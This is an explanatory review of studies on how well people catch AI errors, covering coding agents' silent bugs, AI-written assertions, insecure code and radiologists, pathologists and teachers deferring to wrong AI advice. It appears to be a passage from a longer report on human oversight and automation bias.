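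The students' mistake matters more for oversight because it came from real knowledge. They had recently taken exams on reinforcement learning, the technique the robots used, and knew that numbers can help explain why a system failed. But they gave the robot credit for numbers that had no labels, which they couldn't use to diagnose anything.

The students ranked the robot with the numbers as more intelligent than the one that announced its moves, while the online workers had no reliable preference. Ehsan and colleagues concluded that people with an AI background were more likely to trust numbers too much.

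The students were even more impressed by the robot that gave reasons, ranking it first on all five measures, including confidence that it could do its job. The online workers found that robot friendlier than the one that announced its moves, but otherwise had no reliable preference between the two, and they ranked all three robots about the same on intelligence. A separate language program, not the process that chose the moves, produced the reasons in the style of a person thinking aloud. So the AI students may have been more easily won over by a fluent explanation, although a clear preference in one group and an unclear one in the other doesn't establish that the groups differ.

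The study measured perceptions and didn't test whether participants could catch errors. Since the robots performed identically, a participant could reasonably have had equal confidence in all three, but the researchers didn't allow ties. A student who was too impressed by the numbers might still have noticed a robot heading for the lava sooner than an online worker would.

### Computer scientists and psychologists check an AI grader

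Overseers who can't check everything also have to decide what to check. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, October 2025) describes workshops where people had to make this choice while overseeing an AI that marked students' tests. Two groups of three computer science students checked its marks for programming questions, and two groups of three psychologists checked its marks for a psychology exam. All 12 participants had marked students' work before. They had 20 minutes for 82 answers, or about 15 seconds for each.

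Most participants in all four groups began by marking the answers themselves and comparing their marks with the AI's, but they soon found they did not have enough time. All the groups then favoured checking a selection, especially answers with zero marks, full marks or unusual content, where they expected the AI to do worst.

The groups' other ideas did not divide neatly by profession. One computer science group wanted to find students whom the AI had wrongly failed. The other preferred answers that were fun to check, and designed a "Board of Shame" for sharing strange ones. One psychology group suggested skimming the answers, while the other separated finding errors from fixing them. A computer science group and a psychology group left out the button for approving each test, so that overseers wouldn't slip back into marking everything.

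These plans would catch different errors. An overseer who looks only for wrongly failed students will miss every answer the AI marked too generously. One psychologist wanted to start where the AI was least confident, which works only if the AI tends to be less confident when it is wrong.

The workshops can't show which profession would make better overseers. Faas and colleagues wanted ideas for better software, so they collected people's experiences and designs instead of measuring how often people caught errors. The two professions also checked different material, and the psychologists were older and further into their careers. Studying computer science also doesn't necessarily give someone a technical AI background. Both professions started by redoing the AI's work, and that is probably more informative than any difference between them.

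### How often do AI safety researchers agree?

Judging research is harder than marking a programming test because there may be no answer sheet. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked ten AI safety researchers, with six months to four years of experience, to judge 135 research proposals. The AI model Claude Opus 4.6 had written three proposals for each of 45 questions about AI safety. Four researchers scored every proposal from 1 to 5 and said how confident they were. They then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

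Researchers tested whether AI models could predict which of two proposals an expert would prefer. The best model matched the experts' choices 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for other experts.

To estimate the 77%, Baig and colleagues selected clear preferences, where a researcher was strongly confident after discussion and had scored one proposal at least two points above another. They treated that researcher's preference as the "right" answer. They used each proposal in at most ten comparisons, which left 92 comparisons.

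They then checked each preference against the scores of researchers who hadn't discussed the proposals with the person who supplied it. This was simple when both proposals answered the same question, because the same researchers had scored both. But 74 of the 92 comparisons were between proposals for different questions, which often had no such researcher in common. For these, Baig and colleagues took one outside researcher's score for each proposal and treated the proposal with the higher score as the preferred one. They excluded seven comparisons that were ties. In the other 85, the outside scores agreed with the original preference 77.4% of the time.

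If all 85 comparisons were independent, the margin of error would be about nine percentage points either way. It is probably wider, because some proposals appear several times and one researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferences. When Baig and colleagues varied which comparisons they removed to stay within the limit of ten, the estimate ranged from 70% to 82%.

The figure also comes from unusually clear cases. Before discussion, and with preferences of every confidence level included, researchers agreed on proposals for the same question only 53% of the time, barely above the 50% expected by chance. Discussion alone didn't raise agreement, which was 49% afterwards. Agreement reached 68% only among strongly confident preferences after discussion, and was higher still when the scores were at least two points apart.

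Agreement isn't the same as accuracy, but a simple model relates them. Suppose one proposal in each comparison really is better, and each researcher independently picks it with probability *p*. Two researchers agree if both are right or both are wrong, so

chance of agreement = *p*² + (1 − *p*)²

Agreement of 77% would then mean that each researcher is right about 87% of the time, and agreement of 53% would mean about 62%. The true figures could be lower if researchers trained in the same field tend to make the same mistakes, because they would then agree on wrong answers more often.

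Recordings of the discussions help explain why specialists disagree. In 17% of cases, one of them had misread the proposal. In 23%, they had different expectations, for example about how widely a technique would work, and in 21% they disagreed about how to weigh a proposal's importance, novelty and practicality. More careful reading would prevent the misreadings, but specialists could still expect different results from an experiment that nobody has run. If a laboratory lets one specialist approve an AI's research plans, another would probably reject many of them.

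### The missing comparison

Baig and colleagues recruited only specialists, so we can't tell from their results whether outsiders would have judged the proposals worse. To test whether a technical AI background helps, researchers would have to give AI specialists and other people the same outputs with the same seeded errors, then compare both catch rates and false-alarm rates. Very few studies do this, and nearly all the studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used lay people or crowd workers.

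The two groups would also need to be equally good at the task. This is hard to arrange with code, because most AI engineers can program. It would be easier with a task such as reading the emissions tables that Beck and colleagues used, since people get little practice at reading company reports from building AI systems.

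## Which programmers catch the bugs in AI-written code?

In the experiment with the refund bug, Dissanayake and colleagues asked participants separately about their Python skill and their experience with AI agents. Those who rated themselves better at Python fixed more of the agent's bugs. Experience with agents made no detectable difference, although the study was too small to detect a modest one.

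### Six functions from a coding agent

Each of the 36 participants had a coding agent write six short Python functions. Two were correct. Two had a visible failure, such as returning nothing, which made the automatic tests fail and displayed a comment explaining the problem. The other two had a silent defect that the tests did not catch. Participants could read and edit the code, run it on their own examples and question the agent. They moved on once the tests passed and they were satisfied.

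One function was supposed to merge only overlapping classes in the same room. The agent's code also merged back-to-back classes, such as one ending at 10:00 and another starting at 10:00, because it used <= instead of < to compare the next class's start time with the current one's end time. Only one of the 12 people who got this bug fixed it.

| What the agent's code did wrong | People who fixed it | Average confidence, out of 5 |
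|---|---|---|
| Ignored refunds | 9 of 12 | 4.5 |
| Treated "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | 6 of 12 | 3.8 |
| Kept a member's first listed request for a waiting list, not the earliest | 5 of 11 | 4.3 |
| Kept a machine's first listed status, not the latest | 4 of 12 | 4.0 |
| Dropped people from their second class | 3 of 12 | 4.1 |
| Merged back-to-back classes | 1 of 12 | 4.1 |

Beginners fixed 16.7% of their silent defects, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%. The rank correlation between skill and fixing defects was 0.34 (p = .041). If skill made no difference, a correlation at least this strong would occur by chance about 4% of the time.

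These percentages come from only six beginners, who fixed two defects in total, and seven advanced programmers, who fixed eight. Even if every attempt were independent, the margins of error would run from about 5% to 45% for the beginners and from 33% to 79% for the advanced group. Participants also rated their own skill. Random mistakes in those ratings would make the link between skill and fixing defects look weaker than it is, but consistent overrating could distort it in either direction.

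Counting fixes also leaves out bugs that people noticed but failed to repair, even though an overseer who can only reject bad code would still be useful. There were four such cases, and Dissanayake and colleagues don't say how skilled those people were. If all four involved beginners, then beginners noticed half of their silent defects, nearly as many as the advanced programmers fixed. That's the extreme case, but beginners are the most likely to have trouble with a repair.

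We also don't know how often participants "corrected" code that was already right, so the advanced programmers' advantage could come partly from being more willing to suspect the agent.

### What people did when they found the bug

For 65 of the 71 silent defects with a usable result, participants did more than run the compulsory tests, but many of their checks could not have exposed the bug. In 23 cases they did something generic, such as rerunning the example from the instructions or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 cases they examined a risk that the requirements pointed to, and 35 of those checks produced evidence of the defect. In five cases, the participant had that evidence on the screen but didn't see what it meant.

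One participant noticed that the supplied example never mixed uppercase and lowercase letters. "When I tested that requirement myself, it failed," they said. Thinking of that test takes some sense of where programs fail, which people presumably develop by writing programs and seeing them fail. Knowing that agents make mistakes gives people a reason to check the code, but it doesn't help them think of specific tests, such as trying two classes that share a boundary.

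The experiment was also a rather unfavourable test of AI experience, because all six silent defects were ordinary mistakes that a human programmer might have made. Someone who had learned the particular ways agents fail would have had little chance to use that knowledge. By contrast, the experiment in which AI-literate programmers resisted more bad advice used an error that came directly from what the AI couldn't see.

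Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they fixed the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it. Some of the extra time must have gone into the repair, so the difference in time spent looking for the defect was smaller.

Their confidence was much less informative. Of the 43 silent defects that people missed, they handed over 34 (79%) with a confidence rating of 4 or 5 out of 5. Less experienced participants fixed fewer bugs but were no less confident than the others. *Why reviewing AI-generated code is devilishly hard* (Spinellis, 2026) explains this by arguing that programmers who change unfamiliar code without AI must understand it first or the attempt will fail, whereas they can approve an AI's change without understanding it and see nothing go wrong at the time. One of Dissanayake and colleagues' participants described running the test cases and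 then accepting code they only partly understood. Spinellis expects junior programmers to be more at risk, because judging code takes much the same skill as writing it.

Asking people how thoroughly they had checked worked better, but only for comparing a person with themselves. Sixteen participants fixed one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated themselves 0.93 points more thorough, on a five-point scale, for the one they fixed. A person who generally gave high ratings was not reliably more thorough than a person who gave low ones. (Participants gave these ratings after the task, so finding a bug may have made some of them feel thorough.)

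Recent failures may also matter. Participants fixed 28% of silent defects in the first three tasks and 51% in the last three, after the researchers showed them how their earlier solutions had performed. They didn't check more often in the second half, but more of their checks tested something relevant. The rise in the share fixed is about as large as the gap between beginners and intermediate programmers, though practice could explain part of it. Participants also fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only one of 11 when a correct function came in between. The complacency account would predict this difference, but the second figure comes from only six people.

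### How much could 36 people reveal about AI experience?

The correlation between experience with agents and fixing defects had a p-value above .48, which in a sample of 36 means it was between about −0.12 and 0.12. Dissanayake and colleagues conclude that people who often delegate to agents were no more thorough or effective than people who don't, but their data support only the weaker claim that there was no sign of a large difference.

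The usual test of a correlation *r* among *n* people calculates

t = *r*√(*n* − 2) / √(1 − *r*²)

With 36 people, t has to be beyond about 2.03 in either direction to be statistically significant, which requires a correlation of at least 0.33. But a true correlation of 0.33 would pass this test only about half the time, because samples vary. For an 80% chance of passing, the true correlation has to satisfy

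artanh(*r*) ≈ (1.96 + 0.84) / √(*n* − 3)

where artanh is a function that stretches correlations so that they vary in a regular way. For 36 people this gives a correlation of about 0.45, which would be unusually strong for a personal trait and a score based on two bugs.

Suppose the true correlation between experience with agents and fixing bugs were −0.3. Judging by how many participants fixed neither, one or both of their silent defects, someone one standard deviation below average in experience would fix about 50% of them, and someone one standard deviation above average about 28%. That gap would matter to an employer, but an experiment with 36 people would miss an effect of that size, in either direction, more than half the time. Researchers would need about 194 people to have an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.2.

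The result for Python skill is uncertain for the same reason. The correlation of 0.34 is barely statistically significant, with a confidence interval from about 0.01 to 0.60. Small studies with barely significant results also tend to overstate the effect. Because the intervals for skill and AI experience overlap, the study doesn't establish that skill matters more.

AI experience could even do some harm that a simple correlation doesn't show. If skilled programmers use agents more, their skill would hide some of the harm. Suppose AI experience has a correlation of 0.3 with skill and none with fixing bugs. Among equally skilled programmers, the correlation between AI experience and fixing bugs would then be about −0.11. There is no evidence that this small effect is real, but a sample of 36 people is too small to rule it out.

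### Judging the checks that an AI writes

Unlike this experiment, a larger one found no advantage for skilled programmers. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman and Murali, 2026) tested 86 people who could read Python, about two-thirds of them professional developers. An assertion is a line of code that checks whether a result meets some condition and raises an error if it doesn't. Some researchers hope people can review short assertions written by an AI instead of reading all of its code. This will work only if people can tell correct assertions from incorrect ones.

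Each participant judged up to ten assertions, each paired with a function they were to assume was correct. They caught 49.0% of the wrong assertions and wrongly flagged 26.1% of the right ones. This gives a d′ of about 0.6, meaning they could tell the two apart, but not well. Their confidence averaged about 4 out of 5 both when they were right and when they were wrong.

The error people missed most often involved a function that returned the numbers two lists had in common, each listed once. For the lists [1, 1, 2] and [1, 4], the answer is a single 1. The wrong assertion required two 1s because it did not remove the duplicate. Only 10% of the people who saw it noticed the error.

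| What the function did | Wrong assertion flagged | Right assertion flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Found the numbers two lists share | 10% | 8% |
| Matched brackets | 82% | 82% |
| Looked for two numbers close together | 18% | 23% |
| Chose the largest valid number in a range | 60% | 39% |
| Tested three numbers, which all had to be integers | 75% | 18% |
| All 26 functions | 49% | 26% |

For the first three functions, people flagged the wrong assertion about as often as the right one, so they were apparently reacting to something other than correctness, perhaps how strange or familiar the assertion looked. These three functions aren't typical, because Kaufman and Murali picked them for a follow-up based on their lopsided results, and only about 14 people on average judged each assertion. For the function that tested three numbers, the wrong assertion left out a requirement that was explicit in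 the instructions, and people could find the error by comparing the two line by line.

Participants took an average of 123 seconds when they caught a wrong assertion and 97 seconds when they accepted one. Because they didn't have to repair anything, these times are better evidence than those from the coding agent experiment that catching errors takes longer. The difference is also much smaller than in that experiment.

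Experience may not make checking AI output much easier. *Feeling Easier, Working Harder* (2026) found that AI help increased the workload of reading code, because people still had to understand the code and also had to compare the AI's output with their own understanding. Programmers who knew Java well read more efficiently without AI, but the study found no sign that AI added less work for them (p = .828).

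Kaufman and Murali also asked ten developers to think aloud. When they decided an assertion was wrong, the developers usually worked through an example that would break it, often to confirm a suspicion. They relied on intuition in 12 of 50 judgements and were wrong in seven of those, though they probably used intuition when an assertion was hard.

In the main experiment, accuracy was not predicted by programming experience, Python expertise, practice at writing assertions or use of language models. This seems to conflict with the finding that better Python programmers fixed more of the agent's bugs. But most of Kaufman and Murali's participants had at least moderate Python skills, so skill varied less and could explain less of the difference in accuracy. Experience may also matter less for judging one line of logic than for working out how to test a whole function.

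The result for AI use has a more specific weakness because Kaufman and Murali looked only at overall accuracy. If half the assertions are wrong, a programmer with the average participant's d′ who catches 60% of the wrong ones has an overall accuracy of 62%. A more trusting programmer with the same d′ who catches only 38% still has an accuracy of 60%. So if using AI had made people readier to approve its work, this analysis could easily have missed it. The result does make it less likely that AI use has a large effect on people's ability to tell right assertions from wrong ones.

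### Do explanations fool beginners more than experts?

AI tools often add comments that explain their code in plain language. *Do Comments and Expertise Still Matter?* (Li, Treude and Turel, 2025) reports a study in which 173 programmers tried a JavaScript problem alone, then saw an AI's solution with or without comments and could revise their own code. Comments changed how much of the AI's solution the programmers adopted, whatever their level of expertise. The researchers had expected comments to have less effect on more experienced programmers, who should need them less.

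Li and colleagues measured how closely people's final code resembled the AI's, which indicates how much the AI persuaded them but not whether they caught any errors. Kaufman and Murali tested whether comments help people catch errors and found no overall effect on accuracy. People were less accurate with comments that left out part of what the assertion required than with exact ones. Those who saw the incomplete comments were right 54% of the time, compared with 63% for people who saw no comment, though this gap may be due to chance. They were also more confident. Together, the experiments suggest that a comment can make code more persuasive without making its errors easier to find, and that expertise may offer little protection against this.

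### Security flaws

Code can do everything its users ask and still be dangerous. In *Insecure by design?*, Glas, Nirschl and colleagues describe a ChatGPT-written program that lets people upload files to a website. Uploads work, but a visitor can also overwrite other files or upload a malicious program. A reviewer who tries a few ordinary uploads won't find these flaws.

Flaws like this are common in AI-written code. *Beyond Passing Tests* (2026), a systematic review, describes one set of tests in which attacks succeeded against about half of the AI-written programs that otherwise worked correctly. In another, most working solutions from coding agents were insecure, even when the request included hints about the vulnerability.

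The best-known experiment on people and insecure AI code is now old. In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 47 people five security-related programming tasks. Those with an AI assistant wrote less secure code than those without one, but were more likely to believe their code was secure. Sandoval and colleagues found a smaller problem in another early experiment, cited in *Using AI Assistants in Software Development* (2024). People who wrote C code with an assistant produced only about 10% more security bugs than people who worked without one.

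Both experiments compared people who had an AI assistant with people who didn't, so the comparison doesn't show whether a regular user would catch more of the assistant's flaws than a newcomer. The participants who had the assistant also wrote some of the code themselves, so some of the flaws may have been their own.

There is little evidence on whether seniority helps. Glas and colleagues say experienced developers are generally more aware of the risks and have the knowledge to spot insecure code, but add that these developers can also trust the AI too much. For the first claim they cite *Using AI Assistants in Software Development*, a qualitative study, which can record how vigilant developers believe they are but can't measure how many flaws they catch.

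Instructions may matter more than seniority. In a qualitative laboratory study, *The AI tool can't make it any worse*, Yardim, Serafini and colleagues (2026) asked 21 participants to write code that stored passwords securely, with AI help available. Participants put convenience ahead of security, but explicit instructions about security could change this. So a senior developer asked only whether an upload feature works might approve an unsafe one, while a less experienced colleague told to look for possible attacks might not. This is a guess, since the participants were writing code, not reviewing it.

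### Outside the laboratory

Tests with bugs planted in short functions may not show how well programmers catch bugs at work, where they know the code and have colleagues to help. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for signs of missed bugs at a company that had set its engineers a "2x" target. If reviewers were missing more bugs in AI-written changes, the engineers who submitted those changes should have had to fix them more often afterward.

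Engineers submitted more bug fixes after AI-labelled changes, but this seems to be because they were busier. Within a week of an AI-labelled change, the same engineer was 5.3 percentage points more likely to submit a bug fix than after other changes (the base rate was 45.5%), and 4.8 points more likely to submit a new feature. After accounting for other follow-up work, the excess of fixes over features was only 0.3 points, well within chance (p = .78).

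This is mildly reassuring about AI-written code in ordinary use, but the measure includes only bugs that somebody found quickly and that the original engineer fixed. The bug that merges back-to-back classes might go unnoticed for months, and a security flaw until an attack. The measure also can't show which reviewers missed the most bugs.

Another workplace experiment concerns what developers believe about AI, which could affect how carefully they check its work. For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (2025), Becker, Rush and colleagues at the non-profit METR recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The researchers randomly decided for each of 246 real tasks whether the developer could use AI.

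The developers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%. AI increased it by 19%, yet afterwards they still thought AI had saved them 20%. They misjudged AI's effect even though they weren't bad at estimating in general. Their forecasts for individual tasks had a correlation of about 0.6 with the time those tasks took.

Experience with the tools didn't obviously help. Developers who had already used Cursor, the AI code editor that most of them worked in, slowed down about as much as those who hadn't, and developers didn't clearly improve over their first 30 to 50 hours of use. These comparisons are weak because there were only 16 developers.

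These results don't show that the developers missed bugs. They accepted fewer than 44% of the AI's suggestions, most reported making major changes to its code, and their projects had strict review standards. They spent about 9% of their working time reviewing and cleaning up the AI's code, so good oversight may explain part of the slowdown. The experiment shows, however, that people can work with an AI for many hours, examine its output closely and still be wrong about whether it saves them time.

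The slowdown itself is out of date. METR (2026) repeated the experiment with tools from late 2025 and estimated that AI cut the time tasks took by 18% for ten of the original developers and by 4% for 47 new ones, although both margins of error included no change. Those figures probably understate the benefit, because some developers refused to take part if they had to do half their work without AI, and 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do by hand. By July 2026, Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, estimated that coding agents had more than doubled the output of researchers at Anthropic, though some colleagues at METR disagreed. A developer who says today that AI saves time is therefore more likely to be right than one who said so in early 2025, but METR still warns that developers' estimates of the gain can be quite unreliable.

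## Does expertise in the task itself protect a reviewer?

Better Python programmers fixed more of a coding agent's bugs in one experiment, but programming skill made no difference in a larger one where people judged single lines of code. Researchers can test this more directly in medicine by showing the same scan and the same wrong advice to doctors with very different amounts of practice.

### Radiologists given the wrong answer

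In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch, Chen and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to read 50 mammograms with what appeared to be an AI assistant. The radiologists assigned each mammogram a BI-RADS category, a standard classification that helps doctors decide what to do next. The researchers controlled the "AI" suggestions. The first ten were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

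| | Inexperienced (11 readers) | Moderately experienced (11 readers) | Very experienced (5 readers) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chose the right category when the AI was right | 79.7% | 81.3% | 82.3% |
| Chose the right category when the AI was wrong | 19.8% | 24.8% | 45.5% |

When the AI was wrong, the most experienced readers did more than twice as well as the inexperienced ones, but they still got more than half of those mammograms wrong. The middle group did little better than the inexperienced group. The most experienced group had worked for more than 15 years on average, according to RSNA's *AI Bias May Impair Radiologist Accuracy on Mammogram* (2023). Reviewers may therefore need many years of experience before it protects them much, although five people are too few to show how many.

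The very experienced readers rejected more of the AI's wrong suggestions without rejecting more of its correct ones. In the first row of the table, where the AI was right, anyone who chose the wrong category must have rejected a correct suggestion. That happened about 20% of the time in the inexperienced group and 18% in the very experienced group. This suggests that the very experienced readers didn't do better just by ignoring the AI more often.

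If every wrong answer on the 12 misleading cases came from accepting the AI's suggestion, d′ would be about 0 for the inexperienced readers, 0.2 for the middle group and 0.8 for the very experienced. These figures are minimums because a reader could reject the AI's suggestion and then choose another wrong BI-RADS category.

This comparison doesn't show how well the radiologists would have read the same mammograms without AI. The experts may have done better on the misleading cases because they read mammograms better, whatever advice they get. In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, by contrast, nine readers examined 20 brain scans both with and without AI. Some of the AI's alarms were false. For example, it marked a harmless variation, an artery that divides and rejoins, as a possible aneurysm.

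| Scans with a false AI alarm that readers rated unremarkable | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 63.3% | 23.3% |
| Moderately experienced | 60.0% | 46.7% |
| Very experienced | 63.3% | 63.3% |

Without the AI, the three groups were about equally good at dismissing these scans, but they responded differently when it disagreed with them. That is better evidence that experience protects people from bad advice itself, although each percentage comes from only 30 readings, probably by three people. A reader who moved from "unremarkable" to a slight suspicion would also count as having changed, even if they would not have acted on it.

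Both experiments mainly show commission errors, in which people follow a wrong suggestion. Omission errors may be harder for an expert to avoid. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes an experiment in which the median reader's cancer detection rate fell from 71% to 39% when the AI wrongly gave the all-clear. The readers also looked at the cancers less often and for less time, which gave them less chance to use their knowledge of what a tumour looks like.

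None of these figures is a good estimate of how often radiologists miss an AI's errors at work. *Augmentation or erosion?* makes this point about Dratsch and colleagues' experiment, because the readers responded to a simulated AI rather than a product in use. An AI that is wrong in 12 of 40 cases should also make an attentive reader suspicious.

### Why experience may not predict who benefits

Another group of researchers found that experience poorly predicted which radiologists benefit from AI. They compared how 140 radiologists judged chest X-rays with and without help from a working AI. The radiologists estimated the probability, from 0 to 100, that each patient had each of 15 findings, such as a collapsed lung. The researchers then measured how much closer each radiologist's estimates came to a reference probability with the AI's help.

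Averaged over all 15 findings, AI's effect ranged from making a radiologist's estimates 1.3 points worse to making them 1.4 points better. Years of experience did not predict who would gain, and neither did specialising in chest radiology or having used AI tools before. The researchers also used all three facts together to divide the radiologists into a group expected to benefit more and a group expected to benefit less. The first group gained 0.07 points and the second gained 0.09. With a perfect predictor, the two groups' gains would have differed by about 0.8 points.

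This is consistent with the mammography result, because the AI was rarely badly wrong. When its estimate was within 20 points of the reference, as it was in about 176,000 of the judgements, its help reduced the radiologists' error by 0.7 points. When its estimate was more than 80 points away, which happened in only 371 judgements, its help increased their error by 17 points, so radiologists were vulnerable to very bad advice.

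But those 371 judgements made up at most about 0.2% of the total. Suppose inexperienced radiologists lost 25 points on them and experienced radiologists lost only 8. That threefold difference in resistance to bad advice would change the average benefit by less than 0.04 points. Dratsch and colleagues could detect such a difference because they made 30% of the suggestions wrong and reported those cases separately.

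Experts who avoid an AI's mistakes may also miss the benefit of its correct advice. In a related experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found that AI predictions did not improve professional radiologists' performance on average (*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). The radiologists gave the predictions too little weight. They also treated the AI's view and their own as independent evidence, which can lead to counting the same evidence twice when both come from the same X-ray. Average benefit alone doesn't show whether a reviewer avoids the AI's mistakes. An expert who ignores the AI completely avoids them but gains nothing, and a novice who is misled by them can have the same average result by gaining as much from the AI's correct advice.

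For an employer choosing overseers, the accuracy of a person's final decisions matters more than how much that person benefits from AI. Radiologists who were more accurate without AI were generally still more accurate with it. So a test of unaided skill would help to pick good reviewers, though it would not show who gains most from AI.

The researchers found no link between radiologists' unaided skill and their benefit from AI when they measured skill on one set of X-rays and benefit on another. When they used the same X-rays for both, weaker radiologists seemed to gain more, but unusually bad scores tend to be followed by better ones, with or without AI.

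### Pathologists who moved halfway

In many decisions, a person can follow an AI's advice partway. Rosbach and colleagues studied this with 28 pathology experts, more than half of whom had over 15 years of experience. Each expert estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images, then repeated the task two weeks later with an AI's estimate on the screen. Such estimates help determine, among other things, whether a sample has enough tumour cells for a DNA test that needs at least 25%, so the researchers counted an estimate as correct if it was on the right side of 25%.

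Suppose the true figure is 20% and the pathologist's first estimate is also 20%, but the AI's estimate is 40%. A pathologist who settles on 30% has weighted the two estimates equally, which seems reasonable, but has replaced a correct estimate with a wrong one. The experts did roughly this. In a model of their final estimates, their own first estimate had a weight of 0.55 and the AI's had a weight of 0.44, so the AI's poorer estimates still pulled the experts towards them.

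In 38 of the 560 estimates made with AI, or about 7%, an expert followed the AI's error from the right side of the 25% cutoff to the wrong side. In 29, the AI helped an expert move from the wrong side to the right side. The AI still brought the estimates closer to the truth on average. When the experts had no time limit, their average error fell from 13.6 to 11.7 percentage points. A hospital could therefore truthfully report that its pathologists' estimates had become more accurate with AI, even though more of their decisions about the DNA test were wrong.

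The 7% also understates how often wrong advice changed a correct estimate, because it is a share of all estimates, including those where the AI was right or the expert had already been wrong. If there were 140 cases where the expert had been right and the AI was wrong, the 38 changed estimates would be 27% of them. But some of those changes may have had nothing to do with the AI. People's estimates vary from day to day, and nobody in the experiment made the second estimate without AI for comparison.

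More experienced pathologists relied on the AI less. Rosbach and colleagues scored reliance from 0, for ignoring the AI's figure, to 1, for adopting it. Each step up through four bands of experience was associated with a score 0.06 lower, or 0.18 lower for people with more than 15 years of experience than for those with less than five. But this score, like the switch fraction, counts movement towards both good and bad advice. Also, only two participants had less than five years of experience.

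People who were more confident in their own estimates before they saw the AI's relied on it slightly less, but people who were more confident while using it relied on it more. The second result could mean that confidence leads people to accept advice, or that agreeing with an AI makes them feel confident.

The AI overturned 19 correct decisions with a ten-second countdown and 19 without it. But in those cases, the final estimates were an average of 28 percentage points from the truth with the countdown, compared with 19 without it.

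### Teachers and an unfair mark

Tumour cells are hard to count by eye, so an expert could reasonably defer to software. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, gave 1,339 teachers in Greece a much easier task. Each saw a student's answers to a five-part exercise in the teacher's own subject, along with a list of which parts were right and a proposed mark of 5 out of 10, which was always wrong.

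For some teachers, the student had four parts right and deserved 8, so the 5 was harsh. For the others, the student had only one part right and deserved 2, so the 5 was lenient. In both cases, a teacher who kept the 5 would be three points away from the fair mark. The researchers also told each teacher, at random, that the 5 came from either a colleague or an AI grading system. The teachers then gave their own mark.

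| | Fair mark | Average distance from it after a colleague's 5 | Average distance from it after an AI's 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harsh error | 8 | 1.38 points | 1.58 points |
| Lenient error | 2 | 1.93 points | 1.81 points |

When the error was harsh, teachers ended up further from the fair mark if they believed an AI had made it. After adjusting for differences between teachers, such as subject and age, Goulas and colleagues put the gap at 0.30 points, with a confidence interval from 0.10 to 0.50. This is 22% of the average distance after a colleague's harsh mark. (The unadjusted difference is only 14%.)

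These are average distances, not the share of teachers who corrected the mark. An average of 1.58 could mean that about half the teachers accepted the 5 and the rest corrected it fully, or that nearly all of them corrected it about halfway. So the experiment doesn't give a catch rate, although press reports describe teachers as "less likely" to correct the AI.

The AI label made no reliable difference to how well teachers caught lenient errors. They weren't good at catching them from either the AI or a colleague, and the table shows that in both cases their marks stayed further from the fair mark than when the error was harsh.

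Some teachers may have seen that the work deserved a 2 but not wanted to give it. In comments after the experiment, one teacher asked how to grade a child who would be married off at 12 if held back a year. So a mark that is too high doesn't prove that the teacher missed the error. Kindness is a weaker explanation for uncorrected errors that made the mark too low, since a kind teacher had reason to raise it.

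Teachers' years of experience did not significantly change the effect of the AI label. The extra deference to the AI's harsh marks was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or rated their own technological literacy highly. In each of these groups, the AI label added roughly half a point to the distance from the fair mark. Goulas and colleagues advise caution about these results because the margins of error for some groups overlap.

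Monash Business School's *AI blind spot* describes the younger, better qualified and more technologically confident teachers as the least likely to challenge a harsh AI mark. The estimates don't establish this, because they compare how each group treated an AI with how the same group treated a colleague. Suppose confident teachers end up 1.2 points from the fair mark after a colleague's harsh error and 1.6 points after an AI's, while other teachers end up 1.6 points away after either. Labelling the mark as an AI's would then affect only the confident teachers, but both groups would correct the AI equally well, and the confident teachers would differ only in being better at correcting colleagues.

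The teachers in this study also rated their own technological literacy, so the result isn't evidence that understanding AI makes people worse at the job.

The teachers did not trust AI to grade. On a scale from −5 to 5, their willingness to let it grade averaged about −1, and they rated the ethics of doing so slightly lower. Nearly half, however, used AI tools at least weekly to prepare lessons. They thought less of the AI grader than of a human colleague who had given the same mark. But when the AI marked harshly, "distrust didn't make them more vigilant," Megalokonomou said in an interview with Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*.

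That finding is about teachers in general, and doesn't show that the most distrustful did no better than the most trusting. For lenient errors, teachers who thought less of the grader did correct its mark more fully. A group can distrust AI on average and still defer to it while its more sceptical members defer less, so the finding is compatible with Beck and colleagues' result that people with a low opinion of AI missed fewer of its errors.

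It is unclear why the AI's harsh marks carried more weight. Goulas and colleagues suggest that strictness made the AI seem competent, and say that teachers rated a harsh AI as more able than a harsh colleague. But elsewhere they report that teachers rated humans as more able than the AI, whether the marking was harsh or lenient. The teachers also gave these ratings after marking the work, so some may have been justifying the marks they had just given.

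### Noticing an error without correcting it

The teachers' marks don't show whether someone failed to notice an error or noticed it and left it alone. *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) recorded the two separately. Twelve people with a university degree and some teaching experience scored 12 educational videos from 1 to 5 on ten qualities, such as factual accuracy and pacing. They then saw an AI's scores with its reasons, said how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own scores.

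The researchers had changed some of the AI's scores by at least two points, which left 26 usable seeded errors. They told the experts to verify the AI's scores and not copy them, but did not say they had changed any.

If a low agreement rating counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the seeded errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the correct scores. This gives a d′ of about 1.1, so they could partly distinguish correct scores from incorrect ones. They caught 29% of the two-point errors and 55% of the four-point errors. They caught more of the scores that were too generous (51%) than of those that were too harsh (40%), which is at least consistent with the teachers' deference to harsh AI marks.

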